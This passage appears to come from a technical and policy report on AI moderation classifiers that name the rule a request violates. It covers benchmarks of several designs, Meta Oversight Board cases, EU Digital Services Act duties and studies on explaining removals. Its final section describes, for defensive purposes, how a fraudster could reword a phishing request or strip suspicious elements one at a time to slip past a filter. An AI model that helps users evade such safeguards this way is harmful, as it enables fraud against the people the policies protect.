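The filter helped more. On 10,000 posts, 80% of them safe, the large model alone was 81.2% accurate. Adding the filter raised accuracy to 86.5% and cut computing time by more than half. Averaged over the risky categories, precision rose from 52% to 59% and recall from 79% to 80%, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In a ten-day live trial on a tenth of the platform's content, recall was 79% but precision was only 51%, meaning that about half the time Hi-Guard named a risk, the name was wrong or the post was safe.

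A violation that the filter misses never reaches the second model. If the filter catches 90% of violations and the second model correctly names 80% of those, the system correctly names 72% of all violations. The filter also makes the policy list harder to change. Li and colleagues trained theirs on posts labelled safe or risky, without the written rules. If the company later banned executable code, a filter like that would probably pass most of it as harmless, even if the second model's prompt clearly stated the new rule.

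#### Down a policy tree

Hu and colleagues' Jev-Guard works down a tree that ends in 73 policies. A 2-billion-parameter model chooses one option at each branch until it reaches a policy. The prompt for the final review includes that policy's rules and no others.

The route was right for 93.1% of 1,000 test cases, compared with 92.4% when the model chose among all 73 descriptions in one step, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither figure measures how well the model works out on its own which policy a request breaks, because the caller tells Jev-Guard what kind of check to run and, for laws and company terms, which document applies. When the model had to choose among kinds of cybersecurity check, its accuracy was 80%.

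They also compared the tree with other ways of presenting the policies, using 128 cases.

| What the model reads | Time | Safe-or-unsafe accuracy | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy found through the tree | 205 ms | 66% | 25 |
| Policy chosen in one step | 152 ms | 69% | 24 |
| Correct policy, supplied by the testers | 74 ms | 67% | 28 |
| All 73 policies | 725 ms | 79% | 21 |

Better routing would improve accuracy little, since accuracy was just as low when the testers supplied the correct policy. The full prompt was slow but caught more violations, missing 11 of 50 unsafe cases while the tree missed 28. It also raised more false alarms, flagging seven of 36 safe cases while the tree flagged one. With so few cases, the 13-point difference in accuracy is barely distinguishable from zero.

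A tree also follows only one route per request. The bank message would need two passes through the tree, and something would have to trigger the second.

### PolicyMem

Bei and colleagues' PolicyMem represents each case, meaning a user's request together with the AI's response, as an arrow of length 1 in a 256-dimensional space. It represents each policy as a *subspace*, a flat region through the origin that contains every combination of eight perpendicular directions. The subspace is called *low-rank* because eight is small compared with 256. The closer the arrow lies to a policy's subspace, the stronger the evidence that the response breaks that policy.

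A language model reads each policy's text, and a small trained network converts the result into the eight directions. The same language model reads the case and produces the arrow. The score is called the *projection energy*:

e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖².

Here z is the arrow and U_p is a table of numbers whose eight columns are the directions of policy p. The formula measures how far the arrow extends along each direction, squares the eight lengths and adds the squares. The result is 1 if the arrow lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if the arrow is perpendicular to it.

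To name policies, the program ranks them by energy. For the safety decision, it reduces the energies to seven numbers, including the highest, the second highest and the average. The language model then classifies the response as safe or unsafe from those numbers alone, without processing the text again.

During training, labelled cases pull each arrow towards the subspaces of the policies it breaks. Another part of the training keeps the subspaces apart with an *overlap penalty*:

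L = Σ ‖U_pᵀ U_q‖²_F, summed over all ordered pairs of different policies p and q.

Each term is the sum of the squared dot products between each direction of one policy and each direction of the other. It is zero if the two subspaces are perpendicular.

#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the space has two dimensions and each policy has one direction, so that its subspace is a line. Credentials lies along (1, 0). The roommate's laptop breaks only the credentials policy, and its arrow is also (1, 0). The bank message breaks both credentials and fraud, and its arrow points midway between the two lines. If fraud lies along (0.6, 0.8), the laptop case has a fraud energy of

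(1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)² = 0.36.

The overlap penalty is 0.6² counted twice, or 0.72. Moving the fraud line changes the results as follows.

| Fraud line | Overlap penalty | Laptop: credentials, fraud | Bank message: credentials, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 | 1, 0.36 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 1.84 | 1, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

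When the lines are close together, the laptop case wrongly gets a high fraud score. When they are perpendicular, that error disappears, but the bank message scores only 0.5 on each policy it breaks. By Pythagoras's theorem, the energies of perpendicular subspaces can't add up to more than 1. Bei and colleagues point out that several policies can have high energy at once, but this requires their subspaces to overlap, which the penalty discourages.

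A long list makes some overlap between the policies' subspaces unavoidable. Bei and colleagues combined the lists from five datasets into 77 policies, which need 616 directions. Their space has 256 dimensions, so at most 32 such policies can be perpendicular to each other. If training had spread the subspaces evenly, the energies for any case would add up to 616/256, or 2.4. In a sample of 400 unsafe cases, the average energy was 0.618 for the policies broken and 0.098 for the rest. Each case left about 75 policies unbroken, so the total comes to around 8. Unsafe cases therefore seem to point in directions that many policies share, much like the general harm direction that other researchers found inside language models.

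#### When the ranking must be right

Bei and colleagues prove a *recovery theorem*, which gives a condition under which every broken policy ranks above every other policy. It treats the arrow as a sum of one component for each of the m broken policies, plus a remainder. The condition is

a_min > (2m − 1) μ a_max + 2ε.

The lengths of the weakest and strongest components are a_min and a_max, and ε is the most that the remainder contributes along any policy's subspace. The overlap μ is the cosine of the smallest angle between any two policies' subspaces, so it is 0 if the subspaces are all perpendicular to each other and 1 if two of them share a direction.

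If the components are equally strong and there is no remainder, the condition becomes μ < 1/(2m − 1). For one broken policy, the condition holds unless two subspaces share a direction. For two, μ must be below 1/3, so the closest subspaces must be more than 70 degrees apart. For three, μ must be below 1/5. In the second row of the two-dimensional example, credentials and fraud had an overlap of 0.6, which is above 1/3, so on a longer list the theorem would give no guarantee for a request that broke both.

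The guarantee is therefore weakest for requests that break several similar policies, where an operator most needs it. If two policies have identical subspaces, they always get the same energy and ranking by energy can't separate them, so operators still need clear policies. PolicyMem also can't apply a rule like "cite the specific policy over the general one" when it scores each policy alone, so a later step would have to do that.

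The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking can still be right when the condition fails. The operator also can't tell from a ranking how many policies to name, so taking the top m works only if they already know m.

#### Mean average precision

Bei and colleagues score the rankings by *mean average precision* (mAP). For one case, go down the ranked list and stop at each policy that the case really breaks. At each stop, calculate the share of policies so far that were correct, then average those shares. The mean over all cases is the mAP. If a classifier ranks the policies for the bank message as fraud, harassment, credentials, personal data, the correct ones are in first and third place and the average precision is

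(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

| Dataset | Policies broken per unsafe case | PolicyMem | Qwen3-8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 1 | 0.810 | 0.563 |
| BingoGuard | 1 | 0.883 | 0.693 |
| BeaverTails | 1.68 | 0.865 | 0.512 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1.60 | 0.863 | 0.518 |
| SafeRLHF | 2.02 | 0.895 | 0.651 |
| Average | | 0.863 | 0.587 |

When a case breaks one policy, ranking that policy second still scores 0.5, so an mAP of 0.863 doesn't mean that 86% of names are right. Given PolicyMem's score on WildGuardMix, its top choice could have been right for anywhere from 62% to about 81% of cases. The scores also don't reflect false alarms, because Bei and colleagues ranked policies only for responses that were actually unsafe.

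PolicyMem was tested on responses, not on requests alone. A harmful response usually states openly what a request may only hint at, so PolicyMem could do worse at screening requests before they reach the answering model. The 3-billion-parameter version is fast enough for that use, at 28 milliseconds per case. Shuffling the policy list never changed PolicyMem's top choice, because it scores each policy separately.

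### Training on labels or reading the policy

PolicyMem did much better than Qwen3-8B, which worked from a prompt alone. PolicyMem was trained on between 13,000 and 136,000 examples from each of the five datasets used in the tests, so labelled data probably explains much of the gap. However, PolicyMem also ranked policies better than two text-reading models that Bei and colleagues trained from the same base model. A trained classifier is the better choice for a stable list with plenty of labels, and OpenAI found the same with its own policy-reading models. Labels also show how reviewers apply a policy, which its text may leave out. This is presumably why precedents helped Jev so much.

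On new policies without labelled examples, however, PolicyMem did worse than a model that read the policies. When Bei and colleagues added the 20 policies of Aegis 2.0 to PolicyMem using only their descriptions, its mAP on them was 0.271, compared with about 0.2 for putting the policies in random order. Qwen3-8B, which read the policies, scored 0.518. With 50 labelled examples per policy, or up to 1,000 in all, PolicyMem reached 93% of its fully trained score for naming the policy. For detecting a violation, it reached 92% of its fully trained level without any examples.

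A classifier can also combine training and reading. Hi-Guard, for example, is trained on labelled posts and has the rules in its prompt. Li and colleagues tested the rules' effect by training their large model with and without them. The rules raised accuracy from 63% to 74% on 14 categories the model had never seen, and from 73% to 76% on familiar ones. But recall on the new categories rose only from 53% to 54%, so the rules mostly helped the model pass safe posts and hardly helped it find new kinds of violation.

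When there are very few examples, retrieving a similar earlier decision can work about as well as fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues had 16 images for each of 11 policies. Fine-tuning the image model LLaVA on them gave an F1 of 0.62 on whether an image broke a policy. Retrieving the most similar earlier decision gave 0.61 without any fine-tuning, and a prompt that listed all the policies gave 0.55.

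#### The cost of changing a policy

Editing the prompt of a policy-reading model takes almost no effort, but the model may not follow the change. Hu and colleagues edited the rules and categories in Jev-Guard's prompt without retraining the model.

| Edit | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Change a rule so that the verdict should flip | 21 of 30 |
| Add a category | 24 of 24 |
| Reverse the order of the categories | 18 of 24 |
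| Delete a category and name a fallback | 12 of 24 |
| Split a category, cases that need the new distinction | 0 of 4 |

Before the category edits, the model got 23 of the 24 cases right. One rule edit cut the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The model still chose "compliant" for all six cases that now broke the rule, although a separate part of it that judges only safety got them right. Adding a new level to the policy tree reduced the number of correctly routed cybersecurity cases from 40 of 50 to 22.

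These tests were small and used a small model, and a stronger model might follow every edit. An operator who changes a policy should still rerun the test on cases where the answer should change and on similar cases where it shouldn't. The operator will therefore need to keep some labelled examples, even for a design that needs none for training.

### Matching the design to the list

For a new list with few labels, it is sensible to start by putting all the policies in one prompt and using the strongest model the operator can afford. Shuffling the list on a few hundred test cases will show whether the order of the policies affects the model's answers. If reviewers record the correct policy for the cases they see, the operator will eventually have enough labels to train a faster model, starting with the policies that come up most often. A company with nine policies and a few thousand requests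 a day may never need one, but a platform with millions of posts a day can't afford to run a large model on every post, so it will want a small encoder or a filter from the start.

The numbers in the table are what researchers tested, not limits of the designs.

| Design | Number of policies | Rate of change | Latency | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies in one prompt | Up to 73, but slow and error-prone at that length | Any; edit the text | One call; 0.7 s with 73 policies | For testing only |
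| One question per policy | Best for a handful | Any; add a question | K calls, which can run at once | For testing only |
| One verdict per policy (AdaGuard) | 5 or 6 on average in training | Any; edit the text | 2.6 to 11.6 s | For testing, once someone has trained the model |
| Choice of one rule (ModQ) | 3 to 6 on average | Moderate; new rules score lower | Short; the model is small | Tens of thousands of moderators' decisions |
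| Small encoder (GLiGuard) | 14 | Slow; new labels untested | 26 to 73 ms | Tens of thousands |
| Filter, then naming (Hi-Guard) | 20 in training, 14 new | Slow, because of the filter | Short for most requests | 28,000 for the filter, 24,000 for naming |
| Policy tree (Jev-Guard) | 73 | Moderate; test every edit | 0.2 s | 378,000 |
| Subspaces (PolicyMem) | 77 | Moderate; about 50 examples per new policy | 28 ms | 13,000 or more per list |

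## Designing a system that can act when the named policy is uncertain

With any design, the classifier will sometimes detect a violation but name the wrong policy. How much harm this causes depends on how the operator uses the policy name.

### Which decisions need the name

An operator can hold a request without naming a policy. If the classifier gives a probability near 1 that the bank message breaks either the credentials policy or the fraud policy, the operator can hold it before working out which. A hold is easy to undo if the request turns out to comply.

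**The notice to the user** does need to name the policy. Suppose an employee pastes in a client's complaint, including account numbers, and asks for a summary. The system correctly blocks the request because it exposes sensitive data, but tells him the reason is trade secrets. He deletes the name of an unreleased product, leaves the account numbers in and tries again. If he appeals instead, he will argue that he revealed no trade secrets, which doesn't address the actual reason for the block.

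The penalty can depend on which policy is named. Meta usually responds to a violation with a strike that expires after a year, but it can permanently disable an account for a single violation in its most serious categories, such as child sexual exploitation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes these rules in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Under rules like these, naming the wrong policy can turn a warning into a ban. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. Nobody verified these complaints, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

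**Specialist review** goes wrong when a case is sent to the wrong queue, or to none, because of the policy named. In a case about a Polish post targeting trans people, the Oversight Board found that Meta sent none of the reports or appeals made under its hate speech policy to human review. One appeal, made under the suicide and self-injury policy, reached a reviewer, who left the post up. Meta later decided that the post broke both policies. Users chose the policies in this case, but a classifier's choice could have the same effect.

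**Mandatory reports** are riskier still. Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the authorities of certain suspected crimes, so their moderation process needs a step for spotting such crimes. The duty depends on what the provider suspects, not on the label its classifier assigns. If the classifier labels a credible death threat as a rude message, the case may never reach anyone who knows about the duty. Labeling a rude message as a death threat can put an innocent person under police suspicion.

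**Repeat-offence counts** compound naming errors. Suppose an operator suspends anyone with three credentials violations, and the classifier names the right policy 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will name all three violations correctly for only 22% (0.6³) of users who commit three. Counting violations of any policy would avoid the problem, but would give a rude text the same weight as a stolen password. Meta has one threshold for standard strikes and another for severe ones, so a naming error matters only if it changes the severity.

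Public statistics can be accurate despite some errors, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In the invented confusion table for the four-policy list, the classifier named harassment 40 times, and 40 requests broke that policy, although ten of those 40 answers were wrong. But it named credentials 28 times and fraud 53 times, when the true figure for each was 40. An analyst could correct the totals using a sample that people have checked, but this wouldn't help a user who got the wrong notice.

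### Two cases in which Meta changed the name

In June 2023 a Facebook user posted a diagram of a gun cartridge with instructions in Arabic for making a firebomb from its parts, and wished victory to the Sudanese army. Meta's classifier flagged the post under the policy on violence and incitement, and Meta removed it within seven minutes. But because of a software bug, Meta told the user that he had broken the policy on hate speech. When he appealed, a human reviewer chose a third policy, on restricted goods and services. Meta later decided that the classifier's original label was correct.

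In *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed that the post had to be removed. But it objected to the notice for giving the wrong reason, because a user can't appeal effectively without knowing the real one. Someone accused of hate speech, for example, will argue that he insulted nobody, which doesn't address a complaint about weapons instructions. The Board also learned that Meta couldn't send a correction to the same message thread, and recommended that the company build a way to fix such mistakes.

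Meta agreed in part. *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan's Conflict*, which contains Meta's reply, says that reviewers enforce the most severe violation they find and keep track of the others. If a second reviewer chose a different policy but the penalty stayed the same, Meta didn't tell the user. It promised to send updated notices after appeals and to explore doing so in other cases.

The classifier named the right policy here, but the notification software and a person made errors. An operator therefore needs to test the notices users receive as well as the classifier's answers. Human reviewers can also name the wrong policy.

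Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes another case, in which Meta removed a cartoon of police violence in Colombia under its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations. When the user appealed, a reviewer upheld the removal under a different policy, the one on violence and incitement. Meta then reviewed the case again and found that the cartoon broke neither policy. Meta had also been automatically removing identical copies. According to the Oversight Board, users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210 of the appeals.

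When two reviewers agree that content breaks the rules but disagree about which rule, the content may not break any. The Sudanese post shows that such content can still be a violation. A change in the named policy should therefore prompt someone to check whether there was a violation at all, but it shouldn't automatically reverse the decision.

### Blocking first and naming later

The system should decide whether to block a request based on the probability that it violates at least one policy, because "compliant" can be the most likely single answer even when a violation is more likely than not.

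The operator may also want to hold a request at a much lower probability if the possible violation is grave. Let p₀ be the probability that the request is compliant, h the cost of wrongly holding it, pⱼ the probability that it breaks policy j, and cⱼ the cost of letting that violation through. If it breaks one policy at most, holding is worthwhile when

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p_K c_K > p₀h.

Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful hold, 20 to a missed credentials violation and 5 to a missed harassment violation. If a request has a 6% chance of breaking the credentials policy, the expected loss is 1.2 for letting it through and 0.94 for holding it, so the operator should hold it. If another request has a 15% chance of breaking the harassment policy, the expected loss is 0.75 for letting it through and 0.85 for holding it, so the operator should let it through, even though it's more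 likely to be a violation than the first request.

A severity ranking can help the system act when it is unsure which policy a request breaks, but the severity of a possible violation shouldn't decide the penalty. If the classifier can't tell whether a request breaks a policy that carries a ban or one that carries a warning, the operator can hold the request as though it broke the stricter policy, then wait for a person to confirm which policy applies before banning anyone. The Oversight Board made a related point in its 2026 decision. For the gravest violations, Meta had no option between a permanent ban and letting strikes accumulate, and the Board suggested that a long but temporary suspension could sometimes be fairer.

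### Falling back to a broader group

If the classifier can identify the general area with confidence but not the specific policy, the notice can name a group of policies. Suppose exactly one policy applies, and the classifier gives credentials a probability of 45%, fraud 40%, harassment 10% and personal data 5%. A notice that named credentials would be wrong more often than right. If credentials and fraud share the heading "theft and deception", that heading has a probability of 85%. An operator could require 80% confidence and name the narrowest policy or group that reaches it.

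For the bank message, the classifier might instead give credentials and fraud 90% each, because both apply. These probabilities can't be added together, but the group notice is still correct, so the operator doesn't need to work out whether the classifier is uncertain between the two policies or has detected violations of both.

A group notice can still be specific. "We blocked this request because it seems to ask for a message that tricks someone into giving up a password" is more informative than the word "credentials" would be, and it's accurate whichever of the two policies applies.

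Policies have to be grouped to suit each use. Credentials and fraud can share a notice, but the security team still needs the specific policy name if it responds to them differently. The record should therefore keep every candidate policy with its score, the version of the policy list, and any later change and who made it. If a reviewer corrects the name, the system can then update the notice, the strike and the statistics together.

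| Action | What it needs | If the policy is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the request | A likely violation | Hold it anyway |
| Explain the block | A policy or group | Name the group and describe the request |
| Send it to specialists | Every plausible policy | Alert each team, starting with the gravest policy |
| Report it to the authorities | The suspected offence | Have a trained person decide quickly |
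| Count a repeat offence | At least the severity | Record it as provisional |
| Ban the account | A confirmed policy | Limit the account temporarily |

### A day with 10,000 requests

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 200 break a policy. The classifier detects 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant requests. That gives

200 × 0.95 = 190 true flags and 9,800 × 0.01 = 98 false ones.

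Among the 190 violations it catches, the classifier names the right specific policy 60% of the time and the right group 90% of the time. The operator can therefore send 114 correct notices that name the specific policy, or 171 that name only the group. Naming only the group cuts the number of violators who get a wrong reason from 76 to 19.

Group names don't help the 98 people who broke no policy, a third of everyone flagged, because any name is wrong for them. Halving the false-alarm rate would prevent 49 mistaken notices, nearly as many as the 57 that group names correct. If only 20 of the 10,000 requests were violations, there would be 19 true flags and about 100 false ones, so better naming would hardly matter. At that rate, the system should tell people that their request *may* break a policy and make it easy for them to object.

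The operator can also use the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier is confident about 100 of the 190 violations and 20 of the 98 false alarms. It names the specific policy correctly for 85 of those 100 violations. For the other 90 violations, it gets the specific policy right 29 times and the policy group right 74 times. The operator could send a specific notice when the classifier is confident and otherwise either name only the group or ask a person.

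| Method | Right reason | Wrong reason | Notices to compliant users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the policy | 114 | 76 | 98 |
| Always name the group | 171 | 19 | 98 |
| Policy if confident, otherwise group | 159 | 31 | 98 |
| Policy if confident, otherwise a person | 175 | 15 | 20 |

The third method gives fewer correct reasons than always naming the group, but 85 of its correct notices are specific. Whether it is the better method depends on how much the detail helps users.

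The last row is calculated for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. He would have to read 168 requests, which would take more than eight hours at three minutes each. If he always recognised a violation but named the right policy only 85% of the time, about 161 violators would get the right reason, hardly more than with the automatic group fallback. Most of the benefit of the review would then come from releasing the 78 compliant requests.

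All of this depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. Mazzoni and Failla found that this was somewhat true of Jev on Facebook's policies and barely true of Laya, so an operator should check whether it is true of their own classifier before relying on it.

### When several names look like intent

A system can also act on the *number* of policies named. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for security teams called *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request*. It works on logs from Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, whose guardrails let an operator ban topics and filter harmful content. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour's logs for blocked requests with more than one policy name attached and totals them by user.

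Elastic reasons that several violations in one request make malicious intent more likely, because the user may be trying to get around security controls. That is plausible for the two texts, which combine a phishing attempt with a threat. But if an operator has separate policies on credentials and fraud, and both names appear in the log for the bank message, the rule would fire for a single act only because the policies overlap. It wouldn't fire for a far worse request that broke only one policy.

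False alarms can also trigger the rule. If nine independent checks each wrongly fire on 5% of compliant requests, about 7% of those requests will get two or more names. With 41 checks, the share would be 61%.

Elastic rates the alert low severity and tells investigators to check, among other things, whether the user is just testing new policies. Its later steps include disabling or limiting the account during the investigation. Before taking those steps, an analyst should read the request and check whether it contains more than one harm.

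An operator can also have the query replace each policy name with its group before counting. The bank message would then count once, as theft and deception, and the two texts would count twice. This works only if overlapping policies are in the same group. Before using the alert to judge anyone, the operator should run it on past requests and check how many matches came from a single act.

### The duty to give reasons

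In the European Union, some operators have to state which rule they applied. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a provider restricts a user because the user's content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. It covers four kinds of restriction:

- limits on the visibility of specific content, including removal and demotion
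- limits on payments
- suspension or termination of the service, in whole or in part
- suspension or termination of the account

The duty applies to all hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Husovec notes that even micro businesses have to comply. The statement, which software can write, must give the facts behind the decision, the ways to challenge it and, where relevant, whether the provider used automation. It must also identify the law or contract term that the provider relied on and explain why the content conflicts with it.

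A provider doesn't have to give a statement of reasons under Article 17 when it restricts deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam, when the authorities ordered the restriction under the Act's own procedure, or when it doesn't have the user's electronic contact details.

Article 17 makes no exception for a provider that is unsure which policy applies, but it requires only as much precision as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The name of a group of policies might therefore be enough if the group is a section of the provider's terms and the statement explains what was wrong with the content. Citing a group that exists only in the classifier's software would be harder to defend, because the user never agreed to it.

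#### Refused chatbot requests

A forum that removes a post clearly owes its user a statement of reasons. It is less clear whether a chatbot that refuses a request owes one too, and that depends on two questions.

A refusal requires a statement only if the chatbot is a hosting service and the refusal is one of the four restrictions. There is a good argument that a chatbot is a hosting service if it stores users' conversations or lets them publish their own custom chatbots. But an ordinary refusal leaves the user's request visible in the chat, so the provider hasn't removed or demoted anything. Calling the refusal a partial suspension of the service is a stretch, because the user can immediately ask something else. The more natural reading is that a single refusal doesn't require a statement. Suspending an account over its requests, or taking down a custom chatbot, probably does if the provider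 is a hosting service.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Its search function will have to meet extra duties such as risk assessments and independent audits, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the deadline as January 2027. The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 covers ChatGPT's search function, because that article applies to hosting services of any size, and Husovec treats it as an open question whether search engines are hosting services.

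### Whether naming the rule changes behaviour

An operator might explain a block even where no law requires it, hoping the user will follow the rule next time. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from Reddit, where moderators often explain removals in public comments.

Many users don't know what they did wrong. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. This is a correlation, and communities that explain their removals may also treat users better in other ways.

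In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to link explanations for post removals to users' later submissions and to how often moderators removed those. They concluded that communities could get better results by educating users than by punishing them.

Explanations may also affect people who only read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts in two large Reddit communities. It matched users who had seen someone else receive an explanation with similar users who hadn't, and found that the first group went on to post and interact more. A chatbot's refusal is private, so no bystanders see its explanation.

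Much of moderation's effect on users' later behavior may come from the block itself. On Facebook, automated deletion of comments led the commenters to break fewer rules later, according to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022). Hiding comments had no clear effect. The study compared intervening with not intervening, so it can't separate the effect of losing a comment from the effect of learning the rule.

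*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation across 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Longer messages were associated with more "resistance", meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. This association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account too new to post. But messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance. Messages from bots were associated with more compliance than messages from people, which is encouraging for automated notices.

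These results are weaker than the number of events suggests. Only about 131,000 events, or 1%, concerned harmful or illegal content. Moderators may also write longer messages to users who are already causing trouble, which would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect. Zhou and colleagues count users as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor have many more posts removed, which would include someone who learns to word a forbidden post so that moderators miss it.

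A notice doesn't stop everyone. The account in the Oversight Board's 2026 decision had broken at least six of Meta's policies in a year. Meta had restricted it ten times and linked to the relevant policy after each violation, but the owner later posted threats against a journalist.

None of these studies tested refusals by an AI system or compared a correct policy name with a wrong one. The case for naming the right policy to chatbot users rests mainly on fairness and on common sense about what a user needs to know to fix a mistake.

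### Notices that help people evade the policy

The main argument against detailed notices is that they show people how to reword a forbidden request. Cisneros-Velarde sees an advantage in letting users learn which policy a request violated, because they can then change it and resend it, but a fraudster can do the same. If he learns that the bank message broke the credentials policy, he may ask for a text that sends his ex to a "verification page" and never mention a password.

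Sometimes the operator wants the user to rewrite a request. If an employee removes a client's account numbers from his request, the new version complies with the policy, and the same kind of edit works for most policies about what a request contains. But when a policy is about purpose, as with fraud or weapons, the user can change the wording and keep the purpose. Detailed notices are therefore safest for policies on content, and the operator can reasonably say less about policies on purpose.

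Withholding the policy's name also gives less protection than it seems to. The fraudster can tell from a bare refusal that his wording failed. The bank message has only two obviously suspicious elements, the fake bank and the password, so he can remove one at a time and see what gets through. Knowing the name might save him an attempt or two. Limiting repeated attempts, or having a person review a series of similar blocked requests, would hinder him more, and neither requires withholding the name from honest users.

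The notice can also explain the rule without explaining how the classifier works. To comply or appeal, a user needs to know the policy and what in the request seemed to break it. The user doesn't need the classifier's score, the cutoff or a list of the words that raised the score, and these details are the most useful for evasion.

Where Article 17 applies, the provider can't withhold the reasons just because someone might misuse them. The exception for spam covers one kind of misuse, and Husovec describes it as narrow. Where Article 17 doesn't apply, the operator has to weigh the number of attempts that knowing the reason would save a fraudster against the needs of everyone else who gets a notice. In the worked example, those people include 98 who broke no policy and can't contest the block properly without knowing the reason.
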